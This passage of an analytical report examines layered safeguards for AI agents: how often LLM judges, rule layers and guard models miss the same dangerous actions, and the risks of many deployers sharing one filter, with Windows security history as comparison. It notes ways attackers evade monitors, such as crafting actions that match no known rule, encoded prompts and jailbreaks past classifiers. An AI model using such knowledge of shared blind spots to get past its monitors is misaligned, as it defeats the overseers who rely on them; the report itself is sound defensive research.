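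This also affects how useful a fourth judge appears. Yang took each possible set of three judges and counted how many extra dangerous actions the rules or the remaining judge would catch. Added up over the four sets, the rules caught 86 more and a fourth judge 22 more under the strict count. Under the lenient count, the figures were 31 and 21. One action can appear in several of these sets, so the effect is easier to see with a single set:

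| Layers | Dangerous actions let through, lenient count | Dangerous actions let through, strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude judges | 26 | 32 |
| Three Claude judges and GPT-5.5 | 5 | 19 |
| Three Claude judges and the rules | 4 | 4 |
| All five | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 helps the Claude judges almost as much as the rules do if the shop's staff check every escalation, but much less if nobody checks.

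A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added. Yang added a pack of cloud-service rules to the rule layer, which cut its strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the pack caught nothing that any set of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, yet it caught a few that the judges had missed.

### Judges from three companies

Pairing GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge gave 1.34 to 1.44 independent layers under the strict count, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. This small advantage may not be real, because GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older collection in which nobody recorded the exact model version and the judge received actions in much larger batches.

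Yang therefore tested a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on two of the three collections of actions, with better records. Its pairings with the other four judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as a pair of Claude judges. The pairing with GPT-5.5 was at the bottom of that range, although the two models come from different companies in different countries. Pairing DeepSeek with the rules was worth 1.83 layers.

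A judge from another company can still be worth adding. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of the 32 dangerous actions that the three Claude judges let through, even under the strict count. But the deployer shouldn't expect a rival's judge to be much more independent than another judge from the same company.

### Rules that have never seen the attack

The rule layer did well partly because its developers had already worked with most of the data. They had tuned it on one collection of 300 actions and used another collection of 630 to find and patch gaps. It missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each. In the third collection, which covered less familiar areas such as cloud accounts and software packages, it missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%.

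A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two are fully independent. On the unfamiliar actions, a judge paired with the rules beat a pair of judges in only one of 12 comparisons under the strict count. That pairing had won all 12 on the collection of 630.

Yang also tried 558 risky command-line scripts from another research team. The rules missed 431 of them, and each of three Claude judges missed between 336 and 407. The misses of the rules and a judge still overlapped less than those of two judges, but they were only about halfway between total overlap and independence.

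The evidence for independence is also weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Yang found no detectable correlation between the rules and the judges, but the data were too limited to rule one out. The rules and all three main collections come from AgentTrust, Yang's own project, so replication by another team would be valuable. Yang also warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. This risk applies less to the shop's refund cap, which checks an amount instead of wording.

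### A different model from the one requested

For the Opus judge, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 and sent the actions in 112 batches, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. Twelve of the substitutions followed a refusal, while 36 were visible only in the response field that named the model. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar collection but only 32% of those in the collection used to tune the rules.

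Yang draws no conclusion about the cause. The pattern resembles the fallback Anthropic describes for Fable, which sends flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8, but Yang's data can't confirm that the same thing happened here. A deployer that used Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as separate judges could end up with Opus 4.8 making both judgments on the riskiest actions.

Changing a judge's version can change its results a lot. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 4 of the 379 harmless ones. When Yang repeated the test with Sonnet 4.6, it missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. The version doesn't explain the whole difference, because older verdicts recorded as coming from Sonnet 4.6 had 38 misses and only 6 false alarms. The overlap between layers was much steadier. In each set of results, two judges shared far more misses than the rules and a judge did.

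### Why models from different companies make the same mistakes

Language models also tend to share errors on tasks unrelated to security. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set with more options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

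One model from Google and another from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A deployer that chose them as separate judges would have had two suppliers but almost identical mistakes on those questions.

After controlling for accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, by about 2 percentage points on the first set of questions and 7 on the second. But accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Part of this could come from the questions, since those that strong models still get wrong may have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

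These percentages don't translate directly into joint miss rates for safeguards. A filter usually has only two answers, so two filters that are both wrong about an attack always agree. What matters is how often both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that is easier to apply to filters. For yes-or-no decisions, its simplest version is

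$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two independent filters that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If two filters with the same accuracy instead agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and both are wrong on 5.5% of cases.

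Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen scored 41%. The bias also extended to similar models from other developers, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't necessarily avoid it.

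The likely mechanism, described by Kim and colleagues, is that a judge relying on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. If the shop's agent misreads an email and proposes a bad refund, a judge that misreads the email in the same way will approve the refund.

Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even in comparisons limited to models from different developers. They could not establish why, and they note that nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

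### Hard questions explain only part of it

A simpler explanation, from Eckhardt and Lee's model, is that some cases are hard for every safeguard. In Yang's data, difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses among judges, depending on how Yang counted reviews and which other safeguards were used to measure difficulty.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that question difficulty played a smaller role. Nine judges from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. Kohli calculated that the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Difficulty explained between 7% and about a third of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, depending on the dataset and method.

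The two studies define difficulty differently, which could explain much of the gap. Yang called an action hard if other safeguards missed it, while Kohli called a question hard if 100 people disagreed about the answer. Some questions that people find easy may still mislead most language models. Those would count as hard by Yang's definition but not by Kohli's.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Safeguards can benefit from such differences between models because one layer that detects an attack can block it even if the others miss it.

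### Different models help more than different prompts

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Rodrigo Pato Nogueira and colleagues ran programs from twelve models on the same tests to see whether programs from different models fail independently. About 66% of pairs of faulty programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. The share rose to 72% on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a program has to handle.

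They then let groups of three programs vote and compared the improvement with what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of that possible improvement, compared with 27% for groups from a single model. Mixing prompts made almost no difference (44% compared with 41%). If safeguards behave similarly, a deployer that adds a layer by giving the same model a second set of instructions will gain little independence. A different model should help more, but not enough to justify multiplying miss rates.

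Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different-looking failures often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall totals and ignored how the input was arranged. Two filters could likewise miss different emails in a test because they share a weakness. An attacker who understood that weakness might find a message that gets past both.

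The study used programming-contest problems and left out the largest models, so its percentages may not hold for current judges. Its stronger models had more distinct failures than its weaker ones, which is hard to reconcile with the trend Kim and Goel found on exam questions. It is therefore still unclear whether a better judge will be more independent.

### What outside filters are made from

Many filters are built from someone else's language model. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open guard models and listed each one's base model.

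| Base model | Developer of the base model | Guard models that use it | Guard models from other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 8 | 2 |
| Llama | Meta | 6 | 1 |
| Gemma | Google | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 1 | 0 |

The developers of the base models made 14 of the 18 guards. The other four came from Nvidia, the research institute Ai2, and a team from Ai2 and Carnegie Mellon University, which all built on another company's model. An outside filter can therefore share a base model with the product it protects. For example, a company that runs its agent on Qwen and adds PolyGuard, the Carnegie Mellon team's filter, would have Qwen in both the agent and the filter.

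Safeguards from different companies can also share training data. Four of Meta's guards and both of Google's were trained partly on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Ai2's filter, WildGuard, uses Mistral and PolyGuard uses Qwen, but *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports that PolyGuard's training data includes machine translations of WildGuard's.

The 18 guards came from several developers and were built on five families of base model, but all of them did badly on encoded harmful prompts. The best F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 55% on those prompts, compared with 91% on the full set. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the encoded prompts got past every guard.

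Shared data can also spoil the tests that deployers use to compare filters. *Baszta* (2026) reports that the developers of a Polish safety classifier had trained it on 899 of the 900 examples in a public benchmark's standard test and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial test. They discovered this only when they audited their sources. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compared ten guards, and the one with the best score on public attacks, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 57 points lower on new ones. Training on test questions may also explain that gap.

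These guard models are not a representative sample of what deployers buy. Several are different sizes of the same product, and all are open models whose makers disclose the base model. There appears to be no public count of how many commercial filters run on a major provider's model or were trained on the same public datasets. A deployer that wants to know whether its outside filter shares a base model with its agent has to ask the vendor.

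## What is the risk when many organisations share one safeguard?

When many organisations share one safeguard, the average number of breaches may stay the same, but the worst year gets much worse, because a flaw that would have exposed one organisation can expose all of them. But the shared safeguard may be better than anything most of them would have bought, and one repair fixes it for everyone. People have argued about this trade-off for more than twenty years, first over Microsoft Windows and later over hiring software.

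### One thousand deployers with a 1% risk each

Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of a breach in a given year. The expected number of breaches is 10, whether they have separate safeguards or share one. If separate safeguards fail independently, most years have between 4 and 16 breaches. If all the deployers share one safeguard and its failure exposes them all, then on average 99 years in 100 have no breaches and one has 1,000.

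For $n$ deployers that each have a breach with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two deployers' breaches.

| Correlation between deployers | Expected breaches | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate safeguards, independent failures) | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
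| 1 (one shared safeguard) | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice between two shops, but across 1,000 shops it more than triples the standard deviation.

Each shop's own risk is 1% in every row, so no shop has a reason to pay extra for a different safeguard. But when many shops fail at once, the harm falls partly on other people. Security firms can help ten shops at once but probably not 1,000, and customers can't switch to another shop if every shop is in trouble.

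A shared safeguard may also be better than the ones it replaces. If it cut each deployer's risk to 0.5%, the expected number of breaches would fall to five. The group would then be better off on average unless each breach did more than twice as much harm when every deployer was breached at once. That seems unlikely for stolen refunds but quite possible for hospitals or banks.

Attackers may have more reason to break a safeguard when more organisations share it. Suppose it costs £50,000 to find a way past a safeguard, and a successful attacker can steal £1,000 from each shop it protects. An attacker would lose money breaking a safeguard that protects one shop, but could steal up to £1 million by breaking one that protects 1,000. However, the provider can spend far more on defense than any shop could, so it is hard to say in advance whether sharing makes a successful attack more or less likely.

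### The argument about Windows

The best-known case against sharing is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), in which seven security experts warned that Microsoft's dominance was a danger to society. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States. The experts' main worry was cascade failure, in which each infected computer attacks the next. The Nimda and Slammer worms had spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Spare computers protect against random faults but don't help if they have the same flaw, so the experts wanted more variety in operating systems. They also accused Microsoft of tying its programs together so tightly that customers couldn't easily leave.

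A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases published the paper. Dan Geer said he lost his job because of it. His employer did business with Microsoft, but both companies denied that Microsoft had played any part, Fisher (2004) reported in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*.

Critics replied that diversity is expensive. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a published exchange, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardize their aircraft to make buying, running and maintaining them cheaper, even though one design defect could then ground the whole fleet. Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, argued in the debate Fisher covered that diversity would have to be extreme to help. Slammer had infected well under 1% of the machines on the internet and still slowed the network measurably, so Charney thought protection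 would take millions of operating systems. This is a good point about network traffic, but it applies less to safeguards, because a shop whose filter still works loses nothing when a scammer gets past another shop's filter.

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, later accepted much of the criticism. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still called monoculture dangerous but found three flaws in the original argument.

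One flaw was that computers with the same operating system still differ in other ways, such as their firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. The Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Similarly, in the 1,000-deployer example, if every shop had its own refund cap and the caps stopped nine in ten attacks that got past the shared filter, the bad year would bring about 100 breaches instead of 1,000. A shared safeguard is therefore most dangerous when deployers have dropped their own safeguards.

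The argument also understated the drawbacks of diversity. One system secured by experts can be safer than two maintained by less expert staff. A small shop that has to choose and configure its own filter is likely to lack that expertise too.

Schneier's further claim that two systems are little better than one, because real biological diversity involves hundreds of varieties, seems too strong. If 1,000 deployers shared one safeguard with a 1 in 100 chance of failing, there would be a 1 in 100 chance that they all had a breach. If half of them used a second safeguard that was equally likely to fail, but independently, that chance would fall to 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least 500 had a breach would nearly double, to about 2%. But filters built on language models often miss the same attacks, so two of them would probably provide less protection than this.

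An attacker can also prepare for several systems at once. Geer described Nimda as having several ways to spread, and an automated attack on shops could similarly try one method for each popular filter. With three filters on the market, the attacker needs three methods instead of 1,000.

Marcus Ranum, another security expert, had opposed the 2003 paper from the start. According to the research firm Securosis, he later argued, among other things, that people install patches at different times. Securosis agreed with his conclusion for other reasons, arguing that companies had become good at recovering from attacks and that some kinds of flaw appear in everyone's software. Prompt injection is one such flaw, since it affects every language model.

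When a safeguard runs on a provider's servers, every customer normally gets the same version at the same moment, so there are fewer accidental differences between customers to slow an attack than there are with Windows. But a repair also reaches every customer at once, while a Windows patch protects only the people who install it.

### Attacks that monoculture makes harder

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, and it asked a group of experts whether this was safe. Their report, Fred Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, which Ken Birman co-wrote, concluded that safety depends on the kind of attack. The last column of the table below gives a rough equivalent for language models.

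| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of identical systems | Equivalent for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes by the people who set up the system | Helps, because experts can check one setup carefully | A shop never turned on its document check |
| Technology | Flaws in the software itself | Hurts, because every copy has the same flaw | A jailbreak gets past the provider's classifier |
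| Trust | One machine's trust in another | Can help, because varied systems give attackers more ways in | An injected agent at a supplier sends bad instructions to a shop's agent |

Trust attacks reverse the comparison for the 1,000 deployers, making one shared safeguard safer than many separate ones. Suppose the deployers are branches of one retail chain, and an attacker who gets into any branch can read the whole customer database. If each branch has its own safeguard with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%. With one shared safeguard, it is 1%. Diversity protects a group that can survive losing some members, but it can be disastrous when a breach of any member exposes the whole group.

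The experts advised the Air Force to go ahead. They believed configuration attacks were the most common kind, though they had no data to confirm this. They expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easy configuration mistakes were gone. To prepare for that, they recommended artificial diversity, in which a tool makes random changes to each copy of a program without changing what it does. Windows Vista already did this by arranging each computer's memory differently, so an attack designed for one machine would often just crash another. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

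### Could a provider give each customer a different filter?

A provider could try something similar by training many versions of its classifier and giving different versions to different customers. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied whether and when several models trained on one dataset can fail together as rarely as models trained on separate datasets.

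The risk depends on why the models fail. Training usually involves some randomness, such as in the model's starting values. If a model misses an attack because of unlucky starting values, another training run on the same data may catch it. But if the data contain nothing like the attack, every version will probably miss it.

Suppose one attack in 10,000 is of a rare type, and a filter can catch that type only if its training data include an example. With 10,000 randomly chosen training examples, there is a 37% chance that none is of that type. Every version of the filter trained on those data would then miss it. With 50,000 examples, the chance falls to 0.7%.

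Five vendors with 10,000 separate examples each would also have a 0.7% chance of all missing the rare type. But each vendor would have a 37% chance of missing it, so a shop would be much safer with a filter trained on all 50,000 examples. In this simple case, pooling the data makes each customer safer without making it more likely that every customer is exposed. This supports the providers' claim that seeing attacks across many customers is valuable, although independent vendors could get the same benefit by sharing their data.

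Cohen and colleagues also proved that retraining on the same data works well if the training method is replicable. Such a method nearly always produces the same model from different random samples of data, as long as its internal random choices stay the same. Since the sample hardly affects the result, most failures must come from the internal random choices. These are easy to change, so retraining can produce useful variety even without new data.

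The proof assumes that the training data and later inputs come from the same source. An attacker would look for types of attack missing from the data, and retraining doesn't help against those. Varied versions of a classifier would still make it harder for someone who had perfected an attack on one version to reuse it against every customer.

### When every firm picks the better tool and all of them do worse

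Monoculture can do harm even when nobody attacks it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, with the same mistakes. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant who is left.

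Suppose there are three applicants, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the average value of a firm's hire is:

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
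|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| The algorithm | 0.638 | 0.618 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms adopt it and get 0.618, but they would have got 0.621 if both had kept their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the second firm has to hire the next applicant on the same list, including any mistakes that affected the first hire. A separate evaluator would have given the second firm a chance to spot a good applicant whom the algorithm had ranked last.

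The loss here is about 0.5%, and the losses in the paper's own examples are also small. In one example with three firms, the average value was about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss was about 4%. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that the loss can be much larger when a bad hire can do a firm more harm than good, and they left open how large it could get in better-behaved cases.

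Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, total welfare is at least half of the best possible total, for any number of firms and sources. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the earlier paper.) The proof is based on the people the firms would have hired under the best arrangement. If rivals have already hired them, their value still counts towards the total. If they are still available, a firm could have hired someone at least as good on average by changing its source of advice.

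We can't learn much about security from either result. In the hiring model, the loss arises because firms compete for the same applicants, but shops don't compete to block the same attacks. The guarantee of at least half also assumes that no hire has negative value and that each ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. A breach has negative value, and an attacker searches for cases that the safeguard gets wrong. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the loss can be unlimited if rankings can freely violate the second assumption.

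The general warning still applies, because a choice that makes sense for each deployer can be bad for the group. If attackers concentrate on the shared safeguard and its customers' risk rises, some customers will have a reason to leave. But they have no such reason if a simultaneous failure mainly harms outsiders, such as patients who can't find a hospital with working systems.

### The same customer refused everywhere

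A shared system can also keep rejecting the same person. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this outcome homogenization. It measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. The same ratio works for safeguards. The shop's two similar filters, which together missed 6.8% of attacks instead of the 1% expected from independent filters, would score 6.8.

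Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people more often. On three datasets used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably increased the overlap in failures. To their surprise, sharing a base model had mixed effects. The overlap depended heavily on how developers adapted the model. It was consistently greater when they trained only a linear layer on top than when they retrained the whole model. A provider that builds several filters on one base model might therefore reduce the overlap by retraining the whole model for each filter.

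Different models can still reject the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms ranked applicants with randomly chosen language models and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap.

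In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that people have exaggerated the danger of exclusion. Their main point is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms rank applicants. If three people apply for two jobs, one will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If the rankings are random, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of being left out either way. An applicant rejected by one firm may also be hired by the next, even if both use the same ranking, because the first firm has already hired its top choice.

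This reply is convincing for jobs but not for safeguards, because a filter has no fixed number of customers to accept. It blocks every request that scores above a threshold, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm with a fixed threshold would exclude more people from everything. Suppose a customer writes to ten shops, and each shop's filter wrongly blocks 1% of customers. If the filters err independently, about 10% of customers are blocked by at least one shop and practically nobody is blocked by all ten. If the shops share a filter that always treats the same customer the same way, 1% of customers are blocked by all ten and the rest are never blocked. The average number of refusals is the same, but someone whose dialect or medical condition triggers the shared filter can't use any of the shops.

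Hedden and Raghavan also consider gaming, in which people raise their score without becoming better candidates. A single algorithm gives everyone the same target, but when firms use different algorithms, an applicant can pick one firm and game its algorithm. Similarly, an attacker such as a scammer may study the filter that most shops use, or look for one shop with a poor filter.

They find the argument about information more persuasive. Several independent algorithms can together hold more information than one equally good algorithm. But a single shared system could combine them all and do at least as well, though they consider it unclear whether this is feasible in practice. A provider could try it by running several very different filters as one service. Every customer would then have varied layers, but all the layers would depend on one operator.

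### How much agreement should we expect?

Whether two systems agree too much depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent systems. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed that the choice of this baseline can change the conclusion. They reexamined data from two earlier studies, including *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which had measured agreement without accounting for how hard each question was.

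Jo and colleagues used a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. Once they accounted for difficulty, the remaining correlation between models fell sharply, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. Eckhardt and Lee predicted a similar effect for software, and researchers have since found one for safeguards, where hard cases explain part of the overlap.

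The result also depended on which models they compared. When they included only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, because any question that most of them got wrong looked hard. When they added models from other companies, some of those questions proved hard mainly for OpenAI's models, and the correlation appeared. A tester who compares only one provider's filters could likewise blame a shared weakness on the difficulty of the attacks. Adding outside filters to the test would help, unless they have the same weakness.

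Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible model of independence can explain any pattern of agreement. Any measurement of monoculture therefore depends on a judgment about what counts as a fair comparison.

A deployer can avoid part of this problem by measuring the share of attacks that get past both of its filters, which doesn't require a baseline. If 68 of 1,000 attacks get through, the deployer has the same losses whether the cause is a shared model or very hard attacks. The baseline matters when the deployer wants to know whether a different supplier would have caught them.

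### When the shared safeguard itself breaks

A shared safeguard can do damage without an attack if it starts to block harmless requests. In a comment on *Software Monoculture*, the blog version of Schneier's 2010 essay, a reader recalled that McAfee's antivirus software had mistaken a Windows system file for malware and disabled a company's Windows machines, leaving it to work on a few Linux and Mac computers. This is one person's recollection, but a faulty CrowdStrike update caused a larger failure of the same kind in 2024, when it crashed millions of Windows computers.

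The launch of Fable 5 was a milder case, because Anthropic's cautious safeguards caught some harmless requests across all its customers at once. A provider could make a worse mistake, such as releasing a classifier update that treats every refund request as fraud. All 1,000 shops would then stop paying refunds at once. The provider would probably notice quickly, because many shops would complain, and it could restore the old version for all of them. It could also limit the damage by trying each update on 1% of customers first. Gradual release works well against faulty updates because the fault usually shows up soon. It does much less against a hidden weakness that an attacker finds months later, when every customer already has the new version.

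An outage raises a different problem, because each shop has to decide what its software does when the safeguard doesn't respond. Blocking every request until the filter returns closes the help desk, while letting requests through keeps it open without the filter. When shops share a safeguard, an outage affects them all at once, and an attacker who learns of it can target every shop that lets requests through.

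Using a separate company for the filter doesn't necessarily reduce the time a shop spends offline. Suppose the provider's model and an outside filter are each unavailable for 0.1% of the year, or about nine hours. If the shop needs both and their outages don't overlap, it will be offline for about 17.5 hours. If the provider runs the filter on the same systems as the model, both may fail together, and the shop could be offline for only about nine hours. The filter's failure would do little harm then, because the agent it protects would be down too. Separate filters would make it less likely that a filter failure would take all 1,000 shops offline at once, but if the shops all used the same model, a model failure still would.

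## Did computers become safer when Windows shipped with its own firewall and antivirus?

Windows computers probably became safer when Microsoft added a firewall and then an antivirus program, mainly because many of them had no working protection before. There is much less evidence that anyone became safer by switching from another company's product to Microsoft's. Nearly all the infection figures come from Microsoft, which was changing several other things at the same time.

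### Blaster and the firewall that was off by default

A firewall blocks unwanted network traffic. Windows XP had one when it came out in 2001, but it was off by default. In August 2003 the Blaster worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, infected more than 100,000 Windows machines in a week. It could infect a computer without the user clicking on anything, as long as the computer was online and lacked a patch that Microsoft had released in July.

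A few days into the outbreak, Microsoft (2003) advised customers to use a firewall such as the one in XP, turn on automatic updates and install antivirus software. Many victims therefore already had a safeguard against the worm but had never turned it on. Microsoft soon decided to ship new copies of XP with the firewall turned on. According to Bekker's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm*, Steven Lipner, the company's director of security strategy, still thought the old setting had probably been right for 2001. Russ Cooper, a longtime critic of Microsoft's security, said the company had never before changed the defaults of a product already on sale.

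Existing XP users got the new setting in August 2004 with Service Pack 2, a large free update. Some evidence of its effect comes from Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which runs every month on computers with automatic updates and deletes common malware. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reported that 79% of Blaster removals came from the original XP, 21% from XP with Service Pack 1, and almost none from XP with Service Pack 2. The figures for Sasser, a similar worm from spring 2004, followed the same pattern.

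Other protections, rather than the firewall, may explain the improvement. Service Pack 2 included Microsoft's earlier security fixes, and those for the flaws that Blaster and Sasser exploited would have kept out both worms without the firewall. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* lists other changes in the same update, including better automatic updates, memory protection, and safer settings for the browser and email program. Many households were also buying routers, which usually block incoming connections by default. Jason Garms of Microsoft told Naraine that the firewall had brought an "immediate benefit", which is plausible, but the removal figures might have been much the same if it had stayed off.

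A broader comparison also can't isolate the effect of Service Pack 2. *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (Keizer, 2006) reported malware removals adjusted for how often Microsoft's removal tool ran on each version of Windows. Service Pack 2 accounted for 3% of the adjusted total, while the two older versions of XP together accounted for 63%. Matthew Braverman, who wrote Microsoft's analysis, said he couldn't claim that Service Pack 2 was the only reason. Its users were more likely to have automatic updates on and perhaps less likely to open dangerous attachments. The tool also came out in January 2005, after Service Pack 2, so Microsoft compared people who had installed the update with people who hadn't, and had no matching figures for the same computers before and after.

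Microsoft was already getting better at handling worms before it turned the firewall on for existing customers. By the time Sasser appeared, the company had publicized the patch and set up a new emergency-response system, according to eWeek's *Sasser*.

The firewall also didn't stop malware that arrived by other routes. eWeek's *Microsoft*, an article about rootkits, which hide other malware, reported high infection rates on Service Pack 2 as well. Conficker, a worm from late 2008, first spread through a flaw in a Windows network service. Mador, Childs and Misner compare it with Blaster and Sasser in *MS08-067*. A later version of Conficker also guessed weak passwords and copied itself onto removable drives, which a firewall can't inspect.

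### From a paid subscription to a default

Microsoft at first charged for its antivirus software, launching OneCare as a yearly subscription in May 2006. That same year, it argued with rival security companies over access to the core of Windows Vista. One independent lab ranked OneCare last of 17 products in early 2007. In 2009 Microsoft replaced it with Security Essentials, which was free, but people had to find and install it.

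Windows 8, released in October 2012, was the first version of Windows to include real-time antivirus protection by default. Real-time protection checks files when they arrive or are opened, without waiting for the user to request a scan. Microsoft's *Your Antivirus protection has expired. So what?* explains that the built-in program, Windows Defender, ran automatically unless the computer's maker had installed a trial of another vendor's product.

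Alyias, Henry and colleagues (2013), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 14*, used the removal tool to compare computers with and without up-to-date real-time protection from any vendor. In the second half of 2012, about 24% of computers lacked it. Those computers were 5.5 times as likely to have an infection in a given month. The share without protection depended heavily on the version of Windows:

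| Version of Windows | Computers without current protection, late 2012 |
|---|---|
| Windows 7, original release | 28–32% |
| Windows XP, Vista and updated Windows 7 | 18–24% |
| Windows 8 | 7–8% |

Alyias and colleagues think the new default was a significant reason for the low figure on Windows 8. But Windows 8 had been on sale for only about two months, and antivirus trials typically last three, so many of its users were still protected by trials.

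Many of those trials ran out. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 17* (Batchelder, Blackbird and colleagues, 2014) covers antivirus protection in the year to June 2014 on Windows 8 and 8.1 computers outside company networks, most of them presumably in homes.

| State of the antivirus product | Share of computers | Infected in an average month |
|---|---|---|
| On and up to date | 82.7% | 0.6% |
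| On but out of date | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Subscription expired | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Switched off | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| No product at all | 0.2% | 2.4% |

Almost every computer now had an antivirus product, but an expired one was nearly useless because it no longer received updates and so couldn't recognize new malware. Two vendors, which Batchelder and colleagues don't name, accounted for about 88% of the expired products. Computers with an expired product from one of them had infections in 2.9% of months, a higher rate than computers with no antivirus.

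A trial antivirus product from an outside company could therefore leave a computer less protected than if its maker had installed none, in which case Defender would have been running. Windows 8.1 partly fixed this by turning on Defender during an upgrade if the existing antivirus product was incompatible with the new version. The share of computers with expired products fell for several months after the release, then rose again in early 2014, probably because trials ended on computers bought over the holidays.

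### What would happen if everyone had protection?

The 2012 figures allow a rough estimate. Call the infection rate of a protected computer 1, so that the rate of an unprotected one is 5.5. With 24% of computers unprotected, the average is

$$0.76 \times 1 + 0.24 \times 5.5 = 2.08$$
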